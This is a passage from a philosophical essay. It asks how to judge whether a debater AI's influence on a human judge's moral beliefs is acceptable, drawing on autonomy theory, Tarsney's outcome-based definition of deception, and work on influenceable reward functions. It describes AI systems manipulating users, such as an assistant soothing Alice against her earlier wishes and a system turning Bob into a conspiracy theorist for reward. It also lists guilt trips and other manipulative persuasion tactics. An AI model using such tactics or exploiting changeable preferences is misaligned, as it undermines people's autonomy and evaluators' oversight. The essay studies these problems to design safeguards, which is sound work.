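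Weimer thinks that even the earlier condition is too weak. He imagines another addict, Beth, who has the willpower and treatment she would need to quit, but whose addiction keeps her from ever asking whether she should. He also considers Martin Luther, who said he could do no other. Luther's inability to give up his values seems compatible with autonomy. But suppose that on the eve of his hearing someone had shown him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on. If Luther had been unable to take this in, or to act on it, we would start to doubt that he controlled his convictions. Weimer therefore requires that people remain able to recognise when new evidence warrants a review, and to carry it out.

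Luther's case applies to moral debate more easily than the heroin case does. A judge might approve of everything in the debate, including the question about their mother, because they think they needed the jolt. A year later they might conclude that they overestimated what children owe their parents, but each time they try to lower their rating, the guilt returns and they raise it again. Their approval was sincere when they gave it, but it doesn't cover the guilt that now keeps them from lowering their rating.

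A single question after a debate cannot detect this, and Christman's response to Mele does not help. According to Mele, Christman wished to extend the rationality condition from the past to the present, but the judge's problem concerns the future. Designers can treat the difficulty as a fact about the method. If some kinds of influence tend to leave people with beliefs they cannot revise, the explanation should mention this so that judges can consider it before they approve.

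### From resisting the process to rejecting the result

Christman later changed the question. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he describes a revolutionary who discovers that she is so devoted to the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her. She had suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Christman now argues that what matters is her attitude to the devotion given its history, not her attitude to the history itself. People can, for example, think their upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how they turned out.

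His 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* turns this into a full definition, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments, and it has two parts:

- **Competence.** The person can form effective intentions on the basis of the value, and has a general capacity to reflect on it critically.
- **Authenticity.** If the person reflected on the value at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose, they would not be alienated from it. Nothing may distort this reflection.

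A person is alienated from a value when they feel and judge that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of their own life. They feel constrained by the value and want to repudiate it.

Omar's belief fails the 1991 conditions because he would have resisted the guilt that produced it, but it meets the 2009 definition because he knows exactly how it arose and is content to keep it. The 2009 definition gives the better answer if the purpose is to decide whether Omar speaks for himself when he says that children owe their parents care. Christman's interest is political, and a state would treat Omar badly if it dismissed his view because of an unpleasant episode in how he came to hold it.

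A training reward has a different purpose. It strengthens whatever the debater did, and the debater's only contribution to Omar's belief was the guilt. The 1991 question is therefore more useful for training, even though Christman has since revised his account.

Quante's criticism of the newer definition also affects how the test should word its question. He argues that "alienation" can mean either any lack of wholehearted acceptance or a rejection so deep that the person can hardly present a settled sense of themselves to others. The requirement is as excessive as the one Christman wanted to replace if any lack of wholeheartedness counts, and too weak if only deep alienation does. An hour's debate about parents will leave almost nobody deeply alienated, so a test that asked about deep alienation would approve nearly every case. A test that asked for wholehearted approval would be too strict,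 because most people have mixed feelings about losing an argument, however good it was.

### What moral beliefs need in addition

These accounts were built for desires, values and character traits. *Autonomy and Personal History* leaves open whether its model applies to beliefs. Two years later Christman hoped it would cover "many other cognitive and psychological states", but extending it to beliefs is a larger step than it seems.

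Christman argues that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. Such a person is governing themselves by unconventional means. Suppose Piotr wants to visit his mother more often and knows that only shame gets him out of the house. He could ask a friend to shame him every Sunday, and the resulting desire to go would be his own. But shame is a poor way for him to find out whether grown children owe their parents care, because it would push him towards thinking they do whether or not that is true.

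To approve of the process that changed a belief, the judge must think that what moved them counts in favour of the claim, or that it helped them notice something that does. This requirement doesn't presuppose that moral questions have right answers. Someone who thinks that moral views express attitudes and cannot be true or false can still distinguish a consideration that bears on the matter from a remark that merely made them more receptive.

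Some philosophers would count the condition about reasons as part of autonomy anyway. O'Shea argues in *Autonomy and Orthonomy* that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons. He is answering critics who see self-government as an arbitrary kind of psychological harmony and think good government should replace it. If he is right, Christman's account needed that condition for desires too.

The judge still has to decide what counts as a reason when a debate has no answer key, and a judge with poor standards will approve of poor arguments. Any outside correction of those standards would require the test's designers to say which moral considerations are good ones, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

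### Judging by where the belief ends up

Another approach assesses the belief a person ends up with, regardless of how they came to hold it. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is manipulative if it does the same to the addressee's choices. By this definition, a debater who misleads a judge about what children owe their parents is deceptive, even if everything the debater says is true.

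A person is in semi-ideal conditions when they have seen all the available information relevant to the question and have had enough time to deliberate on a question of that difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The person need not reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in them, or nearly, and observe what they endorse. More idealised conditions would tempt researchers to replace observation with their own theory of what a rational person would think.

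He has several reasons for judging outcomes. A persuasive AI system is dangerous in practice because of its effects, and one that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it. Definitions based on intentions also run into the dispute over whether AI systems have intentions. Definitions based on process also count harmless influence as manipulation, because a system can bypass people's deliberation by being so trustworthy that they simply believe it, or by using intuitions and rules of thumb to lead them to wise beliefs.

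The last point explains why a judge seems to be making a mistake when they refuse, out of pride, to endorse a reliable doctor's testimony. The testimony brought the judge closer to what they would think if they knew more.

Tarsney measures people's beliefs against what they themselves would endorse, rather than against the truth, because he wants to rule out paternalism. A system designed to produce justified beliefs might, for example, conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

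His simplest example is a yes-or-no question. A person initially gives a claim probability *p*, but would give it a higher probability, *q*, under semi-ideal conditions. A statement misleads the person if it tends to lower their probability, or if it raises it so far past *q* that they end up further from *q* than they began. That is, it misleads if |*p′* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|, where *p′* is their probability afterwards.

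Suppose the ratings in the debate about parents are probabilities. The judge starts at 0.40 and would settle at 0.60 if fully informed. A move to 0.70 is acceptable because it reduces the judge's distance from the informed value from 0.20 to 0.10. A move to 0.85 is misleading because it increases that distance to 0.25. The limit is 0.80, which is as far from the informed value as the starting point. For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. Using this divergence from the informed value would lower the limit in this example to about 0.78.

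Omar's case shows how the two approaches differ. The question about his mother moved him from 40 to 70. If he would settle at 75 with full information and enough time, the question brought him closer to that and did not mislead him, but if he would settle at 45, the same question misled him badly. In both cases, Omar says no when asked whether he approves of the influence.

Tarsney's definition concerns what a statement *tends* to do, so one lucky result does not clear it. Even so, rewarding the debater whenever guilt leads a judge to the right conclusion would be a mistake, because training would reinforce the use of guilt, which would work equally well for a claim that Omar would reject on reflection. Averaging over many judges and claims could correct for this, since the debater would lose points overall for using guilt if it misled people more than it helped them. But this would require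 finding out what all those judges would believe if they were fully informed.

Tarsney himself considers this "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Evaluators would have to compare what people believed before and after reading the system's output with what they endorsed in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. This would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce new variants faster than anyone could evaluate them. He proposes training separate defensive systems to flag misleading statements and supply missing context, and requiring publishers of AI-generated text to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output.

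The measurement is even harder for moral questions. The available information on what children owe their parents, for example, includes research on ageing and a great deal of philosophy, and nobody knows how long a person would need to think about the question.

The endorsement test takes less work because it gives the judge only one piece of the missing information, how the debater's influence worked. Researchers could still check the test occasionally by putting a few dozen judges through something like Tarsney's conditions. If the passages that judges endorse regularly move people away from their informed views, the test is passing passages it should fail.

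### Whether an origin is a reason to drop a belief

Information about how an influence worked can itself mislead. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, describes genealogical anxiety, the worry that revealing the causal origins of our beliefs will somehow undermine them. One of her examples comes from the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. The gods might still look human, even though the remark feels like an objection to the Greeks' belief that they do. To conclude from a belief's origin that it must be false is the genetic fallacy.

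A more careful critic says that a belief's origin shows it to be unjustified, whether or not it is true. Srinivasan thinks the most promising version of this argument is that knowledge requires a method that could not easily have led to false beliefs. She tests it on her own feminism. A critic tells her that her feminism is a product of leftist indoctrination and that she would not hold it if she had been educated differently. She answers that her method was to reflect on the experiences of women, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, not to believe what people taught her. The critic replies that only someone who already accepts feminism would describe the method so favourably. Srinivasan concludes that there is no neutral description to appeal to, so the critic is begging the question too.

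Whoever writes the explanation of the influence has the same problem. For the passage about the mother, they could write "The debater made you feel guilty, and the guilt raised your rating" or "The debater got you to think about your mother's life, which you had been avoiding," and both might be accurate. A judge is more likely to reject the influence after reading the first explanation than after reading the second.

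An unflattering history can also do lasting damage to a belief worth keeping. Suppose Ruth learns from the explanation that the debater searched her earlier answers for any inconsistency it could use, and that it would have argued the opposite side just as hard for the same reward. This is all accurate but has no bearing on whether her two views were inconsistent. Still, it might shake her enough that she goes back to 40. Srinivasan points out that people who give up a belief under this kind of attack can no longer use it as a premise to argue that they were lucky to have come by it. Once Ruth has lost her conviction, the episode may look to her like a trick, and she has less reason to think otherwise.

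In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan sets out a possible reply to such doubts but does not defend it. On an externalist view, a belief is justified if the method behind it reliably leads to the truth, however things seem to the believer. A person with a reliable method may then dismiss misleading evidence about where the belief came from. This reasoning is circular, and people with unreliable methods can offer it too. That limits its use in a test, since a judge who was tricked could give the same reply as Ruth.

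She also suggests that seeing a moral issue correctly may take attention and empathy as well as inference, and that a change of outlook that resembles a conversion can still be rational. If so, a judge who approves of the question about their mother need not be confused, because the question may have made them notice a person they had been ignoring.

Learning where a belief came from is therefore a reason to re-examine what supports it, and a reason to drop the belief, or part of it, if nothing else supports it. If hearing the number 90 raised a judge's rating by ten points, the judge should drop those ten points because they have no other support. Omar can stay at 70 because he has his argument about fairness. We would need experiments to find out how far real judges follow this advice. If they overreact to unflattering accounts of how they formed a belief, a reward based on whether they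 keep it will penalise sound arguments.

### Feeling played

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives a simpler picture. Jones and Bergen write that people who change their minds through rational persuasion understand how and why their beliefs changed, and so come to endorse the new beliefs authentically. Manipulated people, they write, feel played (a phrase from Susser and colleagues), and if they notice the change at all, they find they cannot understand their own motivations.

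This is not always right, so the wording of the question matters. People don't always keep exactly those beliefs whose origins they approve of. Omar feels manipulated but still endorses his belief, while Lena understands how the argument persuaded her but has since rejected its conclusion.

Jones and Bergen offer the contrast as part of a definition and give no data on how people feel. They acknowledge that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case, and that whether the distinction holds up may be an empirical question. Researchers could easily investigate part of this by asking judges both questions after every debate and counting how many answer like Omar or Lena. If hardly anyone does, designers can use whichever question people find easier.

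### Candidate wordings

Until someone has counted, it is safer to ask about the influence, in words that judges cannot easily mistake for a question about the claim. Each of these wordings assumes the judge has just read the explanation.

| Wording | What speaks for it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "How far do you agree with the claim now?" | It uses the same scale as the earlier ratings, and judges understand it at once. | It rewards Omar's guilt and gives nothing for the argument that Lena found fair. |
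| "Do you approve of having had your mind changed in this way?" | It is the plainest statement of what the endorsement test is about. | "This way" may cover several passages, and judges may approve because they like the result. |
| "Do you object to what this passage did?" | It is close to Christman's first condition, and harmless features such as short sentences pass. | It rewards anything that judges are indifferent to. |
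| "Did this passage give you a good reason to change your view, or help you notice one?" | It adds what beliefs need and desires do not, and a reliable doctor's word can count as a reason. | It relies on the judge's standards, and a judge may credit the passage with a reason found later. |
| "Would the passage still have moved you if the debater had first told you how it would work?" | It catches influence that depends on ignorance, such as the invented remark about thoughtful people. | Judges have to guess, and an open guilt trip may pass. |
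| "Would you let a debater use this method on you again, without knowing which side it would argue for?" | It is about the method, which is what training strengthens, and liking the result no longer helps. | It takes some imagination, and judges may disagree about what counts as the same method. |

The last wording works in a case where most of the others fail, when the judge doesn't mind having been swayed by the number 90. If asked whether a debater may do the same thing again for an unknown side, this judge has a good reason to refuse, because the number might be 10 next time.

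Asking whether the judge would want a debater to do the same thing again works best alongside the question about reasons, with separate answers for each passage. Ruth and Lena would presumably say yes to both questions about the inconsistency. Omar might admit that the question about his mother helped him notice a reason, since it set him thinking on the way home, but he would not want a debater to do that to him again. Requiring a yes to both would therefore deny the debater a reward for making him feel guilty. The judge's new rating of the claim is still worth recording, as long as it doesn't affect the reward, because it shows how often judges keep a belief without approving of how they came to hold it, or the reverse.

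A judge who still feels guilty might say yes to both questions about the guilt trip, and no choice of wording will prevent that.

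## Whose endorsement counts when the influence has changed the judge

A judge who still feels guilty may approve of a guilt trip because the guilt has also changed what they count as fair persuasion. This is one case of the strongest objection to the endorsement test:

1. People evaluate an influence by their own standards, such as which feelings they trust and whose word they accept.
2. An influence can change those standards along with the belief it was meant to change.
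3. If it changes them thoroughly enough, people will endorse the influence whether or not it was acceptable.
4. Endorsement that people would give either way is no evidence that an influence was acceptable.

So if an influence is thorough enough, endorsement cannot show that it was acceptable.

Successful indoctrination is the clearest case of influence that changes the judge. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, imagines a school called Indoctrination High, whose teachers instil beliefs and values as rigid systems that no new evidence can shake. Graduates who learn exactly how the school did this will judge it by the values it gave them, and will probably approve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls accounts of self-government "coherentist" if they consider only whether people's motives fit their own point of view. Such accounts must count a contented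 graduate as self-governing. Critics reply that the graduate's "programmers" are in charge.

An AI system could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

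### How far a debate resembles reprogramming

The most extreme cases come from the philosophy of free will. In one of Alfred Mele's examples, covert manipulation turns a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. In another, which Garnett discusses, a supremely intelligent being called Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will decide thirty years later to do a particular thing she wants done. Ernie deliberates rationally and has excellent self-control, and nothing in his reasoning would reveal Diana's plan.

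The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls this "global manipulation" because it programs all or most of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means. Guilt trips and peer pressure are ordinary manipulation, and the entry notes that few philosophers have explored how the two kinds are connected. Verdicts about Ernie therefore do not automatically apply to someone who has listened to an hour-long debate. Philosophers also disagree about the extreme cases. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's work, suggests that manipulation that reverses someone's values may reduce, but not remove, their blame for what they do next.

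Some evidence suggests that a single conversation leaves people able to object to it. In Smith and colleagues' study of manipulative AI advisers, people who saw the adviser's tactics disclosed during the conversation rated the adviser 0.85 standard deviations less ethical than the control group did, and the gap for good intentions was almost as large. The control group learned of the manipulation only in a debriefing, which puts them closer to the judge in an endorsement test. Their ratings then fell too, and on three of five items they fell more sharply than the ratings of people who already knew. But this adviser was not trying to change anyone's view of manipulation itself.

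A debater could do that without reprogramming anyone, because it only has to change the one standard that the judge will apply to its speech. Suppose Vera, another judge of the debate about parents, hears the question about her mother with an added sentence: "The guilt you feel is your conscience recognising a debt." Her rating rises from 40 to 70. She then reads a true account of how the debater aroused her guilt to raise her rating. She answers that of course it did, since guilt is how people notice what they owe. She would welcome the same method again, whichever side used it. She would still object to an invented statistic, because her standards have changed only on guilt.

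Garnett's account helps show how far the debater's influence on Vera falls short of indoctrination. In that account, how far people are subject to someone else's will depends on how strongly they would reject that person's intention, how much the influence raises the chance of the intended result, and how specific that result is. Ordinary indoctrinators have to make beliefs rigid because they cannot predict what an open-minded person will come to believe. The debater wants a specific result, a higher rating from Vera on one claim, but she can still change her mind next week. Someone who judged debates every day for a year, and heard the sentence about conscience in many of them, would be more like a pupil at Indoctrination High.

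### Williams's critical theory test

The philosopher Bernard Williams discusses the same problem in politics in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). People at the bottom of a hierarchy often accept the story that justifies it. His Critical Principle applies when one group has more power than another and both accept a story that makes this seem right. If the stronger group's power is the basic cause of the weaker group's acceptance, that acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate.

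Williams does not think power discredits every belief it causes. Many pupils are in school only because they have to be, and he calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He also rejects the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's proposal to judge beliefs by whether people could have reached them in a discussion free of improper power. The force of a good argument is a kind of power too, and Williams sees no way to say in advance, in general terms, which kinds are improper. He asks instead whether people would give up a belief if they were to "understand properly how they came to hold" it.

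This test risks going in a circle, because people have to use some beliefs to assess the history of the others. If they use all their current beliefs, Williams observes, almost anything will pass. If an outsider supplies a completely different set, the test adds nothing to the outsider's own opinion. His solution is to start from what people now believe and imagine them criticising it in stages:

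1. They believe that the system is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group, whom Williams calls the instructors, trained them to.
3. They see that the instructors have the authority to teach this only if the system is just, since their authority comes from the system.
4. They see that there are good explanations of why the instructors believe in their own authority, and so teach what they do, which do not imply that the system is just.

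At that point they have no reason left to accept what the instructors taught them. They only had to recognize that this particular source could not support what it taught, which did not take a theory of justice. If they ask the same questions about their geography lessons, they still have reason to accept them. There is no obvious reason to teach these pupils geography unless it was probably true, and the lessons themselves suggest other ways to check.

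Vera can go through similar stages. She believes that guilt reveals debts, but only because the debater told her so while she was feeling guilty. The only support for that claim is her guilt, which supports it only if guilt does reveal debts. The debater earns a reward for moving her, which would explain why it made the claim even if the claim were false. The debater had the same incentive when it pointed out an inconsistency in a judge's views, but the judge could check that by comparing the two views, much as a pupil can check a sum.

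The explanation of the influence could therefore include these steps, so that Vera reads about what supports her new standard as well as about the guilt. Some philosophers would defend the view that guilt can reveal duties, and Vera can keep that view if she already held it or finds an argument for it.

The test has limits. Williams says that people lose their reason for a moral belief when they learn that they hold it only because of someone's power and that it serves that person's interests. Omar found his own argument about fairness on the way home, so he would keep his belief and pass the test, although he resents how the debater treated him. The test also works only on people who can still reflect. Williams mentions the subjects in *Brave New World*, whose rulers have dulled their thinking so much that they never ask whether the system is just.

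Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a rule about knowledge that disqualifies circular reasons for accepting power. He objects that the rule is too broad. Some people may accept a state's justification of itself because its power over *other* people has become part of their social identity. Their acceptance is circular, but the state has not coerced them, so Aytac denies that it dominates them. This is a serious objection to a theory of when states are legitimate, but a weaker one to a test for debates, because a circular reason is a poor reason to reward a debater even if nobody has dominated the judge.

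### The regress and three replies

Williams's stages help Vera only if her reflection is sound, and the debater may have influenced her reflection too. Garnett encounters this difficulty in a condition that closely resembles the endorsement test. Garnett's condition says that an influencer does not subject someone to their will if that person can understand what the influencer intends and by what means, and would not repudiate the intention on learning of it. This allows some non-rational influence, such as hypnosis for a smoker who hires the hypnotist, and forbids some rational influence, such as forcing atheist arguments on a believer who cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence.

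A manipulator could also work on people until they no longer repudiate the manipulation. Garnett therefore adds that the lack of repudiation must not itself come from subjection to someone else's will. This leads to a regress if endorsement is the test of what is acceptable. Vera's approval of the guilt counts only if she came by it in an acceptable way, so she must also endorse how she came to approve, then how she came to endorse that, and so on. Asking her more questions won't help, because she will answer them all by the same standard that led her to approve in the first place.

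Garnett requires only that the repeated check give a definite result, which it often does immediately. Ruth, who changed her mind because of the inconsistency, approves of having done so because she thinks people should not contradict themselves. She held that view before the debate, and the debater had no part in forming it. Her parents and teachers may have, but if that disqualified it, nobody's standards would count.

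Some philosophers explain autonomy by people's desires about their own desires, and *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways they respond to the regress. The structural response, from Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman among others, looks at how a person's attitudes fit together, such as whether a motive agrees with their highest-order desires or long-term plans. This ends the regress but does not answer the objection, since a thorough influence can change those desires and plans too. The procedural response, which the paper attributes to Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Mele, looks at the process. It suggests ending the regress with conditions on the person's reflection instead of asking for another endorsement.

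Christman relies here on his condition that reflection be undistorted, which rules out factors that guarantee the result. Researchers can check for such factors without asking anyone whether they approve of the influence. They can make sure a judge is rested and has time to think. They can also show Vera crude guilt trips for the opposite side, such as a speech saying a decent mother would be ashamed to burden her child. If she endorses every guilt trip they show her, her approval of this one is uninformative.

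It is harder to say in general what distorts reflection. *Personal Autonomy* points out that an account is incomplete if it merely stipulates that certain influences "interfere with" reasoning without explaining why those influences, and not others, are a threat. A list that names drugs and intimidation would not cover a distorting influence such as a sentence about conscience. People can also mislead themselves. Christman describes the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, a married man in love with his cousin, who reflects on his feelings and concludes that they are only a relative's concern.

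Another reply is that anyone who can follow an argument, notice contradictions and revise a belief when given a reason is competent to endorse, wherever those abilities came from. Garnett uses such a threshold of competence to distinguish education from indoctrination. At his imaginary Enlightened College, teachers also shape their pupils on purpose, but they teach them to question what they learn, so the teachers cannot reliably predict what the pupils will conclude. A threshold would exclude graduates of Indoctrination High, but it would admit Ernie, who reasons well, and Vera. It would also protect less against a debater who could predict a particular judge's reasoning in detail, because that debater would have less need to make the judge rigid.

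The most useful reply is to treat endorsement as evidence that an influence is acceptable, which other evidence can outweigh, and not as the definition of acceptable influence. Suppose that half of all passages are acceptable, and that judges endorse 80% of the acceptable ones and 20% of the others. A passage that a judge endorses then has an 80% chance of being acceptable. But if the unacceptable passages all changed the judge's standards as well, and judges endorsed 80% of those too, the chance would be 50%, the same as without the endorsement.

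On this view, endorsement is worthless as a test when the influence was thorough, but it still has value in other cases. Designers therefore need a second opinion from someone whose standards the debate has not changed.

### Four standpoints

To compare possible sources of that opinion, suppose Adam judges the same debate and hears the same passage as Vera, including the sentence about conscience. Like her, he moves from 40 to 70 and approves. But Vera visits her mother every week and already knew how her mother spends her evenings, so only the guilt moved her. Adam has not visited his mother for a year and had avoided thinking about what that was like for her until the passage made him think about it.

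Before the debate, without knowing its subject, both judges wrote rules for the debaters, including "Show me where I contradict myself" and "Don't use my family to make me feel guilty." The table lists predictions of how people in each position would judge the passages. The first column of verdicts is for the passage about inconsistent views.

| Who decides | Inconsistency | Guilt, for Vera | Guilt, for Adam |
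|---|---|---|---|
| The judge afterwards | Endorse | Endorse | Endorse |
| The judge's earlier rules | Endorse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Similar people who never saw the debate | Endorse | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| A mixed panel | Endorse | Mostly refuse | Split |

After the debate, Adam can see that he had been avoiding something, which he could not have seen before. Asking him afterwards avoids wrongly rejecting an influence whose value only became clear once it had worked. The drawback is that Vera, also asked afterwards, would judge her own case by her altered standard.

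Carroll and colleagues give an example of how a system could exploit this. An AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The system scores −100 the first time, because Bob still objects, and 100 each later time, because he is then glad of it. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time.

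Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also judge an interaction from the person's final standpoint. They require the person's dissatisfaction, *D*(*τ*; *θ_T*), to stay within a set tolerance, where *τ* is the whole history of the interaction and *θ_T* is the person's preferences at its end. But they also limit how far and how fast the system may move the person's preferences, compared with a baseline in which the system acts differently. In a debate, the baseline could be a plain summary of both sides' arguments. If people like Vera go from 40 to 50 after reading the summary, the debate has moved her 20 points further, and designers could refuse to reward any extra movement beyond, say, 15 points.

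The limit does not depend on her approval, so a debater can't get around it by changing her standards. But it applies equally to a sound argument that changes people a great deal. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a normative decision, and that leaving people as they are is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from something like discrimination or addiction.

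Before a debate begins, a judge can write down rules for which ways of changing their mind are acceptable, and the debate cannot change what they wrote. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls people's views on this "preference-change preferences". Many people would presumably accept being changed by learning but not by subliminal messages. The rules also need to cover open influence, because an influence can be manipulative even when the person knows about it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes the same point about known influences.

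Earlier rules keep the debater from corrupting the judge's standards, but they also preserve whatever was already wrong with those standards and can block real moral learning. Adam's rule forbids the passage that made him think about his mother, and he may have written the rule partly to avoid thinking about her. A religious fundamentalist could write a rule against all atheist arguments. Carroll and colleagues call a related problem "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, serving his initial wishes means showing him conspiracy theories forever.

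Researchers could recruit people who rate the claim at about 40, as the judge first did, but who never saw the debate. They could describe the passage and its effect to these people and ask whether they would approve of a debater doing this to them. These people do not feel Vera's guilt and are not attached to a rating of 70. They can also consider tactics that no rule mentions. They would probably notice that, in the sentence about conscience, the debater asks the judge to treat the guilt as its own justification.

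Outsiders may also lack the insight the debate gave. An accurate description of Adam's guilt can leave out what he noticed. A fuller description would help, but if seeing the point takes the kind of attention and empathy Srinivasan describes, outsiders may need to go through something like the debate themselves, and then they would no longer be outsiders. They can also share the judge's blind spots, as in Williams's unjust society, where the instructors taught everyone. Finally, outsiders may refuse something the judge has good personal reasons to want. For example, a person who distrusts hypnosis might refuse it on behalf of Garnett's smoker.

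A mixed panel could include people who saw the debate and changed their minds, people who saw it and did not, and people who only read about it, with supporters and opponents of the claim in each group. That way, no single blind spot decides the result. Members who saw the debate can tell the others what Adam noticed, and members who only read about it can ask Vera what she learned, apart from coming to feel guilty.

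The panel needs a voting rule, though, and the rule introduces errors of its own. A majority can refuse an unusual but sound moral argument because most people dislike its conclusion. Requiring unanimity protects minorities but can leave almost nothing to reward. Carroll and colleagues examined a similar requirement, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always meets this requirement, and in many situations it is the only option that does. They also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. A debater that had to satisfy every panel member would learn to make unobjectionable speeches that seldom changed anyone's mind.

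### When the earlier and later judge disagree

Vera and Adam have identical records. Both moved from 40 to 70, both had a rule against the passage, and both later approved of it. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. If the story in his example changes but all the numbers stay the same, the influence that looked sinister may look desirable. A formula that uses only the records can't reward the debater for Adam and not for Vera, so someone has to ask Vera and Adam why they now approve.

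Srinivasan takes from Williams the condition that a change of outlook is vindicated only if people who hold the earlier outlook and people who hold the later one both have reason to see it as an improvement. Vera and Adam could each test their change of mind against this condition by trying to explain it to someone who still rates the claim at 40 and would have written the same rules. Adam can say that he had stopped thinking about what his absence was like for his mother. That person can recognise this as an oversight without first agreeing that children owe their parents care. Vera can only say that she felt guilty and that guilt reveals debts, which gives the other person no reason to see her change as an improvement unless they already trust guilt the way the debater taught her to.

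The condition is hard to meet in ethics. Williams argued that modern ideas of equality could not meet it, because liberals and defenders of the old French monarchy had no shared aim that equality would have served better. Srinivasan objects that Williams is stricter with ethics than with science. He compares scientific theories only with their close ancestors, such as Einstein's physics with Newton's, but expects an ethical outlook to satisfy people who hold any rival outlook. Some moral changes do pass the easier comparison, such as the change from pro-imperial to anti-imperial liberalism.

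An endorsement test only has to compare the judge with someone who thinks as the judge did an hour ago, which is the easier comparison. Adam passes this test. An aristocrat who came to believe in equality during a debate might fail it if he could say nothing that his earlier self would have accepted. The debater who persuaded him would then lose its reward.

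## Finding out what changed the judge's mind and explaining it

Vera and Adam could say whether they approved of the guilt because each had read an accurate account of how it worked. In a real test, someone has to write that account, and the judge can endorse only what the account describes.

A careful reader can use the transcript to describe what the debater did. Finding out which passages changed the judge's mind is harder, because that depends on what the judge would have believed without them, which no transcript records. The evidence could come from the judge, a reader with a list of known tactics, the debaters, or experiments on other people.

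### The judge's own account

Asking the judge takes little effort, and the judge can report things nobody else knows, such as that Adam had been avoiding the thought of his mother's evenings, or that another judge stopped listening halfway through.

When many people give such accounts, the overall pattern can match what experiments find. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI model argues people out of conspiracy theories. They asked participants whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive. The 584 usable answers mostly named facts, evidence and logic that addressed the person's own claims. Experiments by the same researchers also suggested that facts reduced belief.

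However, this analysis left out the participants whose AI partner had instructions to avoid facts and arguments. They heard mostly stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and a few of them changed sides anyway. Their answers would have been the most useful, because most of us would like to have been moved by facts, and these answers might have shown whether people admit that a story moved them.

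*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between how much people said they had learned from a conversation and how far their attitudes moved. Self-reported learning did not predict whether they acted on the issue, for instance by signing a petition. The reported p-values imply only about eight data points, so the correlation is presumably between group averages. The correlation does not show that any one person's account of what changed their mind is right, and psychologists have found that people often sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices.

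### Lists of tactics

A reader who knows what to look for may notice things the judge missed. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) used published research and workshops with academics to draw up an early list for this purpose. They sorted the ways AI systems persuade into six mechanisms and ranked these by how likely each is to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

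| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, misrepresented identity | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaking as "I", simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mimicry, sycophancy | Intermediate |
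| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to someone's views, preferences or personality | Lower |

In the debate about parents, the remark about thoughtful people is social conformity pressure. The question about the mother belongs with fearmongering, because both stir up negative emotions. The passage about the judge's inconsistent views is personalisation. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest because fitting a sound argument to the listener is part of rational persuasion, although it can also make other tactics more effective. They admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

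Google DeepMind later used a shorter list in an evaluation of its model Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. It has eight "manipulative cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group
- doubt in one's environment, such as distrust of the news or of people nearby
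- doubt in one's own perception
- false promises
- social conformity pressure
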